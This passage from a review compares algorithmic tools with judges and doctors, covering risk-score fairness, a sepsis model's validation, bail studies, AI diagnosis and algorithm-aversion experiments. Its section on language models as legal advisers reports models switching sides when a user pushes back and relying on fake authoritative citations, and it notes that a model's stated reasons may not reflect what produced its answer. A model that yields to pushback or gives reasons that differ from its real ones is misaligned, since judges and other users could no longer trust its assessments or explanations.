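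### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

The dispute over whether COMPAS is unfair to Black defendants led researchers to define fairness formally. One definition requires equal error rates, which means that people who will not be rearrested are equally likely to be wrongly flagged as high risk whatever their group, and people who will be rearrested are equally likely to be correctly flagged. Another requires equal predictive value, which means that a flag is correct equally often in every group. No realistic tool can satisfy both definitions when groups have different rearrest rates.

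Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool that flags 60% of those who will have a new arrest and 20% of those who will not:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 800 |
| False alarms (20% of them) | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 43% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in group B. For 75% of flags there to be correct, with the same 120 people still correctly flagged, the tool would have to cut its false alarms from 160 to 40. People in group B who will have no new arrest would then have a 5% chance of being flagged, compared with 20% in group A.

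The same holds for any numbers. If p is a group's rate of new arrests, then:

correct flags / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

If both groups have the same error rates, the last fraction is the same for both, so the left side can be equal only if p is also equal. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that never raises a false alarm.

Real tools can fail both tests at once. In Multnomah County, 16.8% of Black defendants with the violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 6.6% of white defendants with it, so the flag was right more often for Black defendants. But the county's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of Black defendants who had no such arrest and about 8% of white ones. A judge may care more about how often flagged defendants are arrested, while a defendant who would not have reoffended may care more about the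 chance of being flagged. There is no statistical way to choose between these concerns, and the arrest rates that put the two tests in conflict may partly reflect policing.

Most validation studies check only part of a tool's reliability. Desmarais and colleagues found that the pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three comparisons showed lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that comparing error rates might have given a different result. Severson and colleagues could not compare racial groups because 64.6% of their records did not include race.

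### When a tool moves to another hospital

Epic's sepsis model is the standard example of a clinical tool that did worse outside its developer's own tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested an early version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that they measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the model was also poorly calibrated.

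Some of the gap arose because the two sides counted successes and defined sepsis differently. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that arrived after a clinician had stepped in, since those came too late to warn anyone. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

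Later studies suggest that the Michigan result was not an outlier. TechTarget describes a Northwell Health meta-analysis of 22 external validations of Epic's tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a model of unplanned readmission and 0.79 for the Epic Deterioration Index. Because the performance of Epic's tools varies so widely, a hospital cannot judge one tool by the results of another.

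Averages also hide differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis can have the same abnormal vital signs and blood results as patients with it, which makes the two groups harder for the model to distinguish.

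Alerts can become less useful when a tool moves to a ward where the disease is rarer, even if the tool separates sick from healthy patients as well as before. With the error rates from the fairness table, an alert is right 43% of the time on a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Where only 20 do, the tool produces 12 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so an alert is right 6% of the time. A newer sepsis model had a similar problem in a prospective test at four large US health systems. According to the summary on Synapse, a research index, the model ranked patients better, but few of its many alerts were right and results varied greatly between institutions.

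Courts have the same difficulty. The PSA's AUC for missed court was nearly the same in the two New Mexico districts (0.704 and 0.700), but 35% of defendants missed court in one and 21% in the other. A clinic that adopted the German breast-screening thresholds would likewise need to recheck them if it had different scanners or younger patients.

### Language models as legal advisers

Many legal questions have no agreed answer, so researchers cannot calculate an AUC for them. Instead, they change something that should not matter and see whether the output changes. The simplest test is to ask the same question again. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models often reached different conclusions when given the same facts and law again.

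Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models from 2025 a discrimination claim and varied only the prestige of the employer. Average damages were about 1.6 to 3 times as high against the prestigious company, though these averages are rough because they come from ten runs per version. The awards were also highly inconsistent, ranging from $8 million to $35 million for one model and from $20 million to $325 million for another.

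Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, staged contests between AI advocates. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent people had disagreed about the answer. Four language models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as the judge, reading the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, for 24,000 trials in total. Because chance determined which advocate argued which side, a judge that ignored the quality of advocacy would let each advocate win about half the time. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that even split:

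persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

An advocate who wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a value of (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25.

All 20 AI judges favoured the stronger advocates, who typically won 58% to 71% of the time. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. This is worrying for litigants who cannot afford good advocacy, but not all of the effect is error, since judges ought to respond to better arguments. Advocates won slightly more often when the researchers gave them the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal substance played some part. Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether human judges would be less persuadable, because the experiment did not include any.

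Swapping the order of the arguments is a cleaner test because the order has no legal significance. In a further set of trials, the swap changed the winner in 11% to 58% of cases. The highest rate came from GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which had seemed the least persuadable judge on average. It was apparently close to guessing, since random answers would change the winner half the time. When shown only an argument against its original answer, it switched sides in 82% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate in the order test, 11%, and switched sides in only 7% to 11% of the one-sided trials, so its resistance looks more like a stable assessment of the case.

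How a person presents an argument can also affect the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, switched sides in 11% of trials when it received the opposing argument by itself, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. A judge who tests such an assistant by arguing with it may therefore just get agreement.

Invented sources are a further problem. Suttle cites a database of 1,598 court cases involving AI-drafted submissions with made-up references. An error rate can't be calculated from this figure because it covers only the cases that came to light, and nobody knows how many submissions used AI. Giving a model documents to work from is only a partial remedy. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that language models tend to rely on false but authoritative-looking references even when these conflict with what the models had learned, and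 that larger models did so more. A fake precedent in one party's brief could therefore mislead an AI assistant used by the judge.

### Accurate scores and better decisions

Validation becomes harder once people act on a tool's scores. If a court closely supervises everyone who scores 6 and they appear in court because of it, their high scores will look like mistakes in a validation study. Severson and colleagues adjusted for supervision, among other things, and found that each extra point was still associated with about 25% lower odds of appearing in court. Multnomah County used only each person's first score, to separate the prediction from the court's later responses.

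Even a flawless validation would not show whether people make better decisions with the tool. A nurse who receives 208 alerts for 12 cases of sepsis, for example, may stop looking at the alerts. The tool's benefit also depends on what doctors would have done without it. A tool with an AUC of 0.65 that flags patients the doctors would have missed can do more good than one with an AUC of 0.79 that mostly flags patients already on treatment.

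## Unaided doctors and judges compared with algorithms

A tool's value depends on how well doctors and judges decide without it. The easiest part of their performance to measure is how much members of each profession agree with each other. A noise audit measures this directly by having all participants judge the same cases. Court records are more plentiful, but they usually show only one judge's decision in each case.

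### Disagreement among judges and doctors

Random assignment partly makes up for this. If a court assigns asylum claims at random, every judge receives about the same mix over time, so a large gap between their grant rates comes from the judges, not the claims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of asylum and immigration cases found extreme variation among judges despite random assignment. They also report signs of the gambler's fallacy, in which a judge who has just decided one way becomes more likely to decide the next case the other way.

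Differences in grant rates can understate how often judges disagree. If one judge would grant 30 of 100 asylum claims and another would grant 70 of the same 100, they disagree about at least 40 claims and possibly all 100. Two judges with identical rates might grant asylum to entirely different people. Comparing rates measures level noise (differences in judges' average leniency) but not pattern noise (differences in which cases they treat leniently).

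Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, came closer to an audit by matching similar cases among 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In these cases, a magistrate hears from the prosecution and a public defender, then either recommends release on a personal bond or sets an amount of cash bail. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time.

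The gap between these figures is more informative than either figure alone. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5% of the cases, and two people granting bonds at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The agreement expected by chance therefore depends on the mix of decisions among the matched cases. The researchers had already removed about 18% of all decisions because no simple model of the magistrate's decisions could reproduce them. This probably makes the magistrates look more consistent than they were.

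Many of the removed decisions had good explanations. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and traced every one to a form error, events outside the county or details missing from the court's data. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. Two other defendants faced the same recorded charge of family assault, but one attack was much more violent. Someone working only from the database would mistake the use of such details for noise.

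The remaining decisions were mostly easy to predict if one knew which magistrate was deciding. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a decision tree at most five questions deep, using facts such as age and pending cases, matched at least 85% of decisions. But the trees differed between magistrates. When the researchers applied two magistrates' trees to defendants aged 24 or younger, the predictions were opposite 94% of the time.

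Chan, Gentzkow and Yu cite studies in which doctors also differed in how readily they chose aggressive treatments or ordered expensive tests for patients with similar records. Some of these doctors may have responded to facts that the records left out, as the Texas magistrates did. But this cannot explain disagreements between radiologists reading the same scan.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas by the 1940s, and Meehl reviewed the early studies in his 1954 book. In 2000, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues found that formulas generally did as well as the experts or better. A 1943 study of college counsellors fits this pattern.

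More recent work on reoffending shows that the result depends on the set-up. *Psychological AI* objects that COMPAS, despite its many questions, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In the best-known experiment comparing the two, Dressel and Farid asked laypeople to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on all three of the other datasets they tried. The algorithms' lead was especially large when participants did not learn straight away whether each answer was right. Algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions included more risk factors.

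Removing the immediate feedback makes the test more realistic, because a judge who sets bail does not learn right away what the defendant will do. Even then, the task was probably easier than a judge's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants saw only relevant facts in a consistent form, whereas judges must also consider police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments. But the participants were not judges and never saw a defendant, so these experiments cannot show whether judicial experience or private information would have helped.

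Judges may not use much of the extra material. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. A simple rule can work well, but judges may pick the wrong facts or give them the wrong weight. Checking for these errors requires data on real decisions and their outcomes.

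### Why jailed defendants complicate the comparison

The main obstacle to these comparisons is selective labels. For example, a judge might release 600 of 1,000 defendants with identical records and jail the other 400. Of the 600 released, 120 (20%) miss court. To compare the judge with an algorithm, a researcher has to estimate how many of the 400 would have missed court if released. The obvious guess is also 20%, or 80 defendants.

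But the judge may have jailed those 400 because of something that came out at the hearing, such as a plan to leave the state. Perhaps 200 of them would have missed court if released. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would give all 1,000 a risk of 20%, although the true figure is 32%. If the algorithm recommended releasing everyone, the researcher would expect 200 missed court dates (120 + 80), but there would be 320. The algorithm would look better than it is because the judge knew something that wasn't in the data.

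### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made part of the comparison without guessing. They studied bail decisions in New York City, where cases were assigned to judges almost at random and some judges released many more people than others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so other aims had less influence than they would at sentencing.

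In an invented example of the method, a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants, so the two groups have about the same risk. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 miss court. By jailing 200 more people, the strict judge prevents 60 missed court dates.

An algorithm could then choose 200 people to jail from the 900 whom the lenient judge released. The researchers know what all 900 did, so they don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If 90 of the algorithm's 200 missed court, jailing them would have prevented 90 missed court dates, 50% more than the strict judge prevented by jailing the same number.

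The real difference was larger. According to *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023), the strictest judges could have achieved a 75.8% greater reduction in crime while jailing as many people as they did, or the same reduction while jailing only 48.2% as many.

The study's best-known figures come from simulating a new policy for all defendants. The simulated policy cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure does not imply that robberies would fall by the same share.

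These larger claims also need more assumptions. An algorithm that could release anyone might release some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and nobody could observe what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ran the simulation under several assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

The judges had most difficulty with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. The stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just jailing more of the riskiest defendants.

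Part of the reason was the current charge. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as high-risk when it was serious. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, Sunstein (2019) named this "Current Offense Bias" and related it to availability bias, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. Blog of the APA points out that the name has become more prominent than the original finding, to which Kleinberg and colleagues gave two short sentences. Some of these decisions may instead reflect the omitted payoff problem, since a judge may think that a person accused of a serious offence is unlikely to reoffend but would do great harm if they did.

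Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour. The model's decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own, probably because it kept their general policy but dropped the noise in individual decisions. The model also lacked whatever the judges had learned in court. If that information had been very useful and the judges had used it well, the model should have done worse than they did.

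### Which judges make mistakes?

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that pooling judges' decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, assumes that all the judges have the same aims and the same private information. Rambachan instead tested New York City judges one at a time, using decisions from 2008 to 2013. The test allows judges to differ in how bad they consider a missed court date compared with a needless detention. It determines whether any such view, combined with any private information, could explain a judge's decisions.

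Suppose a judge releases some people with long records, and 50% of them miss court. The same judge jails some people with short records, and the decisions of more lenient judges show that at most 30% of them would have missed court. Any limit on risk strict enough to justify jailing the second group would also have required jailing the first. Information that only the judge had cannot justify these decisions, because the percentages already describe the people the judge chose to release and jail.

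At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind, and some of the other 80% may have made them too. The 20% figure depends on the assumption that some facts, such as past missed court dates, affect a judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds a particular outcome. Without an assumption like this, a researcher could attribute any pattern of decisions to the judges' preferences.

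The mistakes mostly involved defendants at the highest and lowest risk, whom the judges treated as more alike than they were. This fits the finding about current charges, since a judge who focuses too much on the charge gives less attention to the record. Rambachan estimates that using an algorithm only where judges make systematic mistakes would be at least as good as the existing system, and could improve a combined measure of missed court dates and detention by up to 20% under worst-case assumptions. Replacing the judges entirely could make the same measure up to 25% worse, depending on how the measure weights the two outcomes.

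The case for handing an algorithm some bail decisions is therefore stronger than the case for handing it all of them. The strength of the case also depends on which algorithm is used. Kleinberg and colleagues and Rambachan built their algorithms for research, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report one comparison in which the much simpler PSA made more errors than judges did.

### Testing for heart attack

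A similar problem arises when emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery, because patients sent home untested have no test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, built an algorithm that estimates each patient's chance of a heart attack. They looked for testing decisions that did not match the estimate, then used the patients' later health to check whether the doctor had made a mistake or had information the algorithm lacked.

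Doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit, and failed to test some patients who needed testing. In slides about this work, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer puts wasted tests at up to 90% and lists missed heart attacks as still the top malpractice claim.

Differences between hospital shifts helped to confirm the result, as differences between judges did in New York. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others. If similar patients arrive on both kinds of shift, comparing their later health shows the effect of the extra testing.

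Financial incentives cannot easily explain the pattern. A hospital that earns money from tests has a reason to order too many, but not to overlook the patients who most need them. Cutting tests across the board would be a poor remedy because it could leave even more high-risk patients untested. Obermeyer proposes testing fewer low-risk patients and giving some of those tests to high-risk patients who now go without.

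The evidence on why doctors make these errors is only suggestive. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to factors that stand out or seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. If they are right, chest pain affects doctors much as the current charge affects judges in bail hearings. It is relevant, but so noticeable that doctors can neglect the rest of the patient's record.

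### Language models in the judge's seat

Bail decisions and heart tests have outcomes that researchers can check later, but appeals do not. Researchers can still give judges and a language model the same case and see what influences each. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

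Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to make it act more like a human judge, but the prompts did not work. The evidence about the judges is limited because there were only 31 of them, or about eight for each of the four versions.

A second replication was about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, a question with a clearer answer. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for 61 judges. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

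Language models gave very inconsistent damages awards in Liu's test, so GPT-5's perfect record does not mean that they are consistent on every legal question. The law on damages often leaves a wide range of possible awards, while choice-of-law rules can lead to a single answer.

Posner and Saran nevertheless suggest that the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they argue that human judges can depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as students did, and argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

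Their first argument is good when a rule works badly in an unusual case, which is the legal version of Meehl's broken leg. It is less persuasive as a defence of what happened in these experiments. If sympathy has no bearing on the legal question, two people who committed the same acts could receive different judgments because one has a more appealing story. The argument also doesn't justify factual and legal errors, which are not deliberate departures from a rule. The comparison with students assumes that experience made the professionals better at this particular task, which the experiment did not test.

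Posner has other reasons for wanting human judges. The reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer, and its training material contains the official justifications for decisions but not judges' actual motives. When a case could go either way, Posner would still prefer that a human decide it, so that people can argue about the decision. This preference is about who should have authority, so it would hold even if the AI were more accurate.

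### Diagnosis up to late 2026

Diagnostic tests usually have a right answer, and language models have outperformed doctors by a wide margin in tests on difficult cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes three of the comparisons below, all cited by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. The fourth appeared in the journal Science in October, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

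| AI system | What the AI worked on | What the doctors had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Google) | 159 simulated patient consultations | Simulated consultations | Favourable ratings for history-taking: AI 85%, doctors 50% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 377 complex real cases | 302 of those cases | Correct diagnosis: AI 60%, doctors 15.9% |
| MAI-DxO (Microsoft), earlier test | 56 difficult cases, with $8,000 to spend on each | No colleagues, textbooks or internet | AI correct about four times as often |
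| MAI-DxO, October 2026 | Complex simulated cases; the AI started with limited information and asked questions | Reference materials | Correct diagnosis: AI 83%, doctors 36% |

The earlier Microsoft test was a poor guide to normal practice because doctors couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the later test, doctors could look things up, and the AI's lead was smaller but still large, at about 2.3 to 1. Other differences between the tests may explain some of the change. The doctors were also generalists, whereas a hospital could send a very difficult case to specialists or have several doctors discuss it. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that work together like a group of doctors.

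In the o3 comparison, the doctors saw only 302 of the model's 377 cases, but this cannot explain the result. The model diagnosed about 226 cases (60%) correctly. Even if these included all 75 cases that the doctors did not see, it would still have solved about 151 of the 302 that they did see, or 50%.

A more serious limitation, which Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the evidence comes from simulations. In a written case, someone has already described the patient's condition and chosen which facts to include. A text-only test also removes information that only a doctor at the bedside would have, such as how ill the patient looks. It removes distractions too, so both doctors and algorithms could perform differently in real clinics.

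Emanuel and colleagues expect AI working without doctors to be ready for some, and maybe many, clinical tasks by 2030. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. But the essay also cites a few studies since 2024 in which doctors alone matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with atypical features.

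## Experiments that change only the label on the advice

AI systems now outperform doctors in many diagnostic tests, so a doctor who discounts their advice because it comes from a machine will make avoidable mistakes. It is hard to tell from ordinary practice whether doctors do this, because a colleague's advice and an AI's usually differ in content and quality, and a doctor may have good reasons to prefer the colleague's. Some researchers therefore give all participants the same advice but tell half that it comes from a person and half that it comes from an algorithm. If the labels are assigned at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the label.

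This design isolates the effect of people's beliefs about the source, but it does not show that those beliefs are wrong. Participants do not know that the advice is identical. A radiologist who has spent years using poor software may sensibly give less weight to advice labeled as AI, and this will count as algorithm aversion in the experiment.

The design also leaves out much of what matters in a hospital or a court. Participants' answers usually don't affect a patient or defendant. Most participants take part only once, so they can't learn how often each source is right. Because the advice is equally good under both labels, the experiment can't show whether people would notice if one source were better.

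### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known study of algorithm aversion, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), used a different design. Its 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some saw how 15 of their own turned out, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction that came close.

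Participants who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The pattern held across five studies, including one in which the alternative was another participant's predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop using a navigation device that picks a slow route, but think little of making the same mistake themselves.

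The model was more accurate here, so avoiding it cost participants money, which makes the result stronger evidence of a mistake than a label experiment could provide. The result is often cited as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but it concerns what people do after they see errors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than the human.

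Logg and colleagues then ran label experiments and found the opposite of aversion, algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the true weight. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the label mentioned an algorithm and 0.30 when it mentioned only other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would move to 174 with the algorithm label and to 177 with the human one.

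The same preference appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers asked to guess the result of the attraction experiment expected aversion to algorithms.

Participants may have inferred the quality of the advice from the labels, though. One version attributed the advice to an algorithm that "ran calculations" on earlier guesses, which may sound more sophisticated than an average. In another experiment, the human source was a single earlier participant, and people can reasonably give one stranger's guess less weight than a computed estimate. Logg and colleagues varied the wording across experiments to rule out explanations that depend on a particular description. Still, participants may have favored the algorithm partly because they had a low opinion of anonymous strangers, whereas a doctor's usual alternative to AI advice is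 a trained colleague.

Appreciation also does not mean that people rely on algorithms enough. The advice about the photograph was almost perfect, so the best weight was close to 1. Participants under-relied on it, giving it less than half that weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and even less when it was labeled as coming from people.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because participants faced different comparisons. People generally move their estimates only about 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, when moving halfway would make them more accurate. Someone who prefers their own forecast to a model's may therefore be overconfident rather than averse to algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Doctors and judges usually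 face this choice, since they have their own opinion of the case.

In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. Doctors and judges may do the same, but the result doesn't prove that experts dislike algorithms, because experts who ignore everybody's advice would produce it too.

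Whether people prefer advice from a person or a computer may also depend on the task. Logg and colleagues review earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. Taste has no outside standard of accuracy, as there is for estimating a weight or predicting a sports result. A diagnosis is closer to these estimates and predictions, and a criminal sentence falls somewhere in between.

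Another proposal is that people welcome algorithms more when deciding for somebody else. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* attributes it to critics who say that Logg and colleagues studied decisions for other people, while the aversion studies were about decisions for oneself. The proposal fits the experiments poorly, because guessing a stranger's weight is not a decision for anyone, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies predicted how other people had done. If it is right, doctors and judges, who decide for others, should be more open to AI advice than their patients and defendants are.

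Seeing an algorithm fail may not always put people off, either. In a 1999 experiment that Logg and colleagues describe, participants still preferred a computer's advice on logic problems after it had made mistakes. *In Praise of Computation* found that people who knew little about an algorithm were about equally divided when choosing between it and a human in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

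### Patients

Laypeople resist AI most consistently when the advice is medical. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni et al., 2019) found that people were reluctant to use automated care and traced this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about them. The resistance disappeared when a doctor made the decision and AI only supported the doctor.

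*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read identical medical advice attributed to a physician, to AI or to both. They considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed partly or wholly to AI, and were less willing to follow it, even if a physician had supposedly supervised the AI.

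*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* compared a doctor using AI with a doctor using an older rule-based tool. With AI, the odds that people called themselves likely rather than unlikely to follow the recommendation were 16% lower (margin of error 1% to 28%). If 80 of every 100 people who gave one of those two answers said they were likely to follow the advice with the older tool, about 77 would say so with AI.

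*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed the advice in a story to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and only about 1% in whether they thought the person in the story should take it. Whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered about as much for credibility as who gave it. Differences this small could still matter in a national screening programme, where a few percentage points would mean thousands of people.

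These participants all reacted to an imagined consultation. A real patient who is in pain, with a doctor in the room recommending treatment, may not care much about the software. Patients also receive advice for themselves and can refuse treatment, while doctors must reach a diagnosis with or without help. The patient studies therefore provide little evidence about whether doctors discount AI.

### Doctors

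The most informative experiment with doctors, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), measured both what they thought of the advice and how they used it. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each participant diagnosed eight cases using written advice, which was right in six and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants were told that it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

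Radiologists rated the quality of advice 0.53 points lower when it had the AI label, about half the 1.00-point difference between their ratings of right and wrong advice. The other doctors rated advice with the AI label 0.22 points lower, which was within the margin of error. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists, the more expert group, showed aversion to AI advice. That is a little too strong, because the estimates were not precise enough to show that the two groups really differed.

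The radiologists do not seem to have followed advice any less when it was labelled as coming from an AI. If they had, the gap in their accuracy between cases with right and wrong advice should have been smaller under the AI label, because a doctor who relies less on advice benefits less when it is right and suffers less when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues found no clear sign of this in either group, and the label made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under both labels, and 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both of the cases in which they received it.

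This test could have missed a moderate difference in reliance. Among radiologists, the margin of error is wide enough that advice could have had up to about 40% less effect under one label than under the other (measured in log-odds, the scale of the statistical model).

Gaube and colleagues suggest several reasons why the label changed doctors' ratings of the advice but not their diagnoses. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or doctors may have given the ratings they thought they should give. The advice also appeared together with the X-ray, so it may have steered doctors before they had formed an opinion. They could then have looked for signs that supported the suggested diagnosis while still thinking poorly of its source. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists about AI would have wrongly expected them to override its advice.

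*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a newer randomised experiment in which internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. Neither found that doctors followed AI advice less. The ratings differed clearly only among radiologists, who were judging advice about their own specialty. The faculty were comparing AI with a specialist whose help an internist might normally seek, and the internal and emergency doctors in the 2021 experiment were in a similar position. Doctors may judge AI most harshly when it does the work they were trained to do.

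The studies' different dates may also explain the difference in their results. Doctors in 2021 had not yet seen language models outperform them on difficult cases, and a doctor who has learned that AI is often right has reason to rate its advice higher. Neither study can separate the effect of time from that of specialty.

Both results could still understate resistance on a real ward, where colleagues know who follows AI. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment that varied the description of the doctor instead of the label on the advice. The 276 clinicians who took part gave lower ratings for skill and competence to physicians who appeared to rely on generative AI for a treatment decision. Ratings fell most when AI seemed to be the main decision-maker, and less when the physician used it only to check a decision. To protect their reputation, doctors might reject AI advice they consider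 sound, and an anonymous online experiment would not detect this.

### Judges

Almost none of these experiments studied sitting judges. The supplement to a large 2025 meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, lists studies of job applicants, restaurant customers, teachers, investors and patients, but no title it lists refers to judges in court. The closest title is about public trust in algorithms used by the police. The experiments that gave judges and GPT models the same cases did not test how judges respond to machine advice.

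In a simple experiment, researchers could give judges the same bail file and the same recommendation, telling some judges that the recommendation came from a risk tool and others that it came from a pretrial officer. This would be especially useful in bail cases because judges in a 1975 study relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges accept advice that readily from a lawyer for one side, researchers need to compare their response to a risk score with their response to human advice, rather than with complete independence.

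Results from doctors are weak evidence about judges, partly because judges are less likely than doctors to learn that they were wrong to reject advice. Judges also give public reasons for many decisions, and may find it harder to defend relying on a private formula than on a probation officer who can answer questions.

### Combining the studies

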